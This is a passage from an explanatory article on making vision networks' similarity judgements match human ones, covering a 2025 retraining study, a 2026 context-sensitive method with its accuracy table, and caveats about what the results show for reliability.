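The same question arises for reliability, and the published paper's main results don't settle it. They compare each network before and after the whole procedure, so the gains on BREEDS and ImageNet-A combine the effect of the human judgements with the effect of copying SigLIP. ViT-B, which gained most on BREEDS, had learned only from ImageNet's labelled photographs, so it probably had the most to gain from a teacher with broader training. Isolating the effect of the human judgements would require subtracting the control's gain on the same tests.

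A network that matches human judgements more closely isn't always more useful, either. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe two adjustments from earlier research. One matched human judgements slightly better than the other but did worse on practical tasks. The other took more care to preserve the fine distinctions the network already made. The new method seems to avoid most of this trade-off.

### Similarity that changes with context

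Even a network that rates similarity much as people do gives the same two pictures the same rating every time, whereas people's judgements depend on what else they are looking at. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this effect of context in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*. Several of them had also worked on the 2025 study.

One of their examples has pictures of a dog, a canoe, and a horse pulling a cart. The horse and cart resembles the dog because both pictures contain animals, and it resembles the canoe because both contain vehicles. Suppose the first similarity is *a* and the second is *v*. If *v* is slightly larger than *a*, the dog is the odd one out. Next to a picture of a deer, people pay more attention to the animals. This raises *a* above *v*, so they choose the canoe instead.

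The method works similarly, but with hundreds of numbers for each picture. A small added network uses the context picture to calculate which combinations of numbers should count more. The original network's activations stay the same.

The data came from an experiment in which people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. The researchers turned each trial into six odd-one-out problems, each containing the two chosen pictures and one of the six rejected ones, with the central picture as the context. They trained the method on about a million trials and tested it on another 126,000. Random guessing would identify the odd one out a third of the time.

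| Network | As it was | Fixed adjustment | Adjustment that depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, original | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, retrained on human similarity | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |
| DINOv2, original | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, retrained on human similarity | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP, original | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, retrained on human similarity | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |

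The first column shows that the 2025 retraining also improved predictions of choices from a different experiment. Taking context into account improved them by another 7 to 10 percentage points over the fixed adjustment. Both adjustments learned from the same trials, so extra human data can't explain the difference.

The way the researchers built the problems may explain some of it, though. The correct answer is always the picture that the person had not chosen as similar to the central one, so a method given the central picture could do well by finding the picture least like it. It would not have to compare the other three with one another, as people would in a true odd-one-out task. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion assumes the two chosen pictures are more similar to each other than to the rejected one, which nobody had asked people to judge.

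The study measures gains only in agreement with human choices. It does not test whether context makes a network label pictures more accurately or cope better with new conditions. Context could even make a system less dependable in some settings. A hospital, for example, might not want the assessment of one scan to depend on which scan was next to it.

### From benchmarks to systems in use

Google DeepMind (2025) described the similarity research as a step towards more "trustworthy AI systems". But the reliability tests behind that claim used collections of photographs and a simple added classifier, not a system that people rely on for a task. Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared people's similarity judgements with those of two models then in public use, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both agreed with people much less than the retrained networks did, but this comparison did not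 measure reliability, and the researchers had not retrained either model.

A trial in real use would also have to account for flaws in human judgement. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that people's judgements contain errors and contradictions and may differ between cultures, so matching them perfectly may be undesirable. For example, training on radiologists' importance maps would penalise a network for using any sign of disease that the radiologists overlook. Linsley and colleagues want more human-like networks for studying vision, but they accept that strategies unlike ours may be highly valuable for analysing biomedical images.
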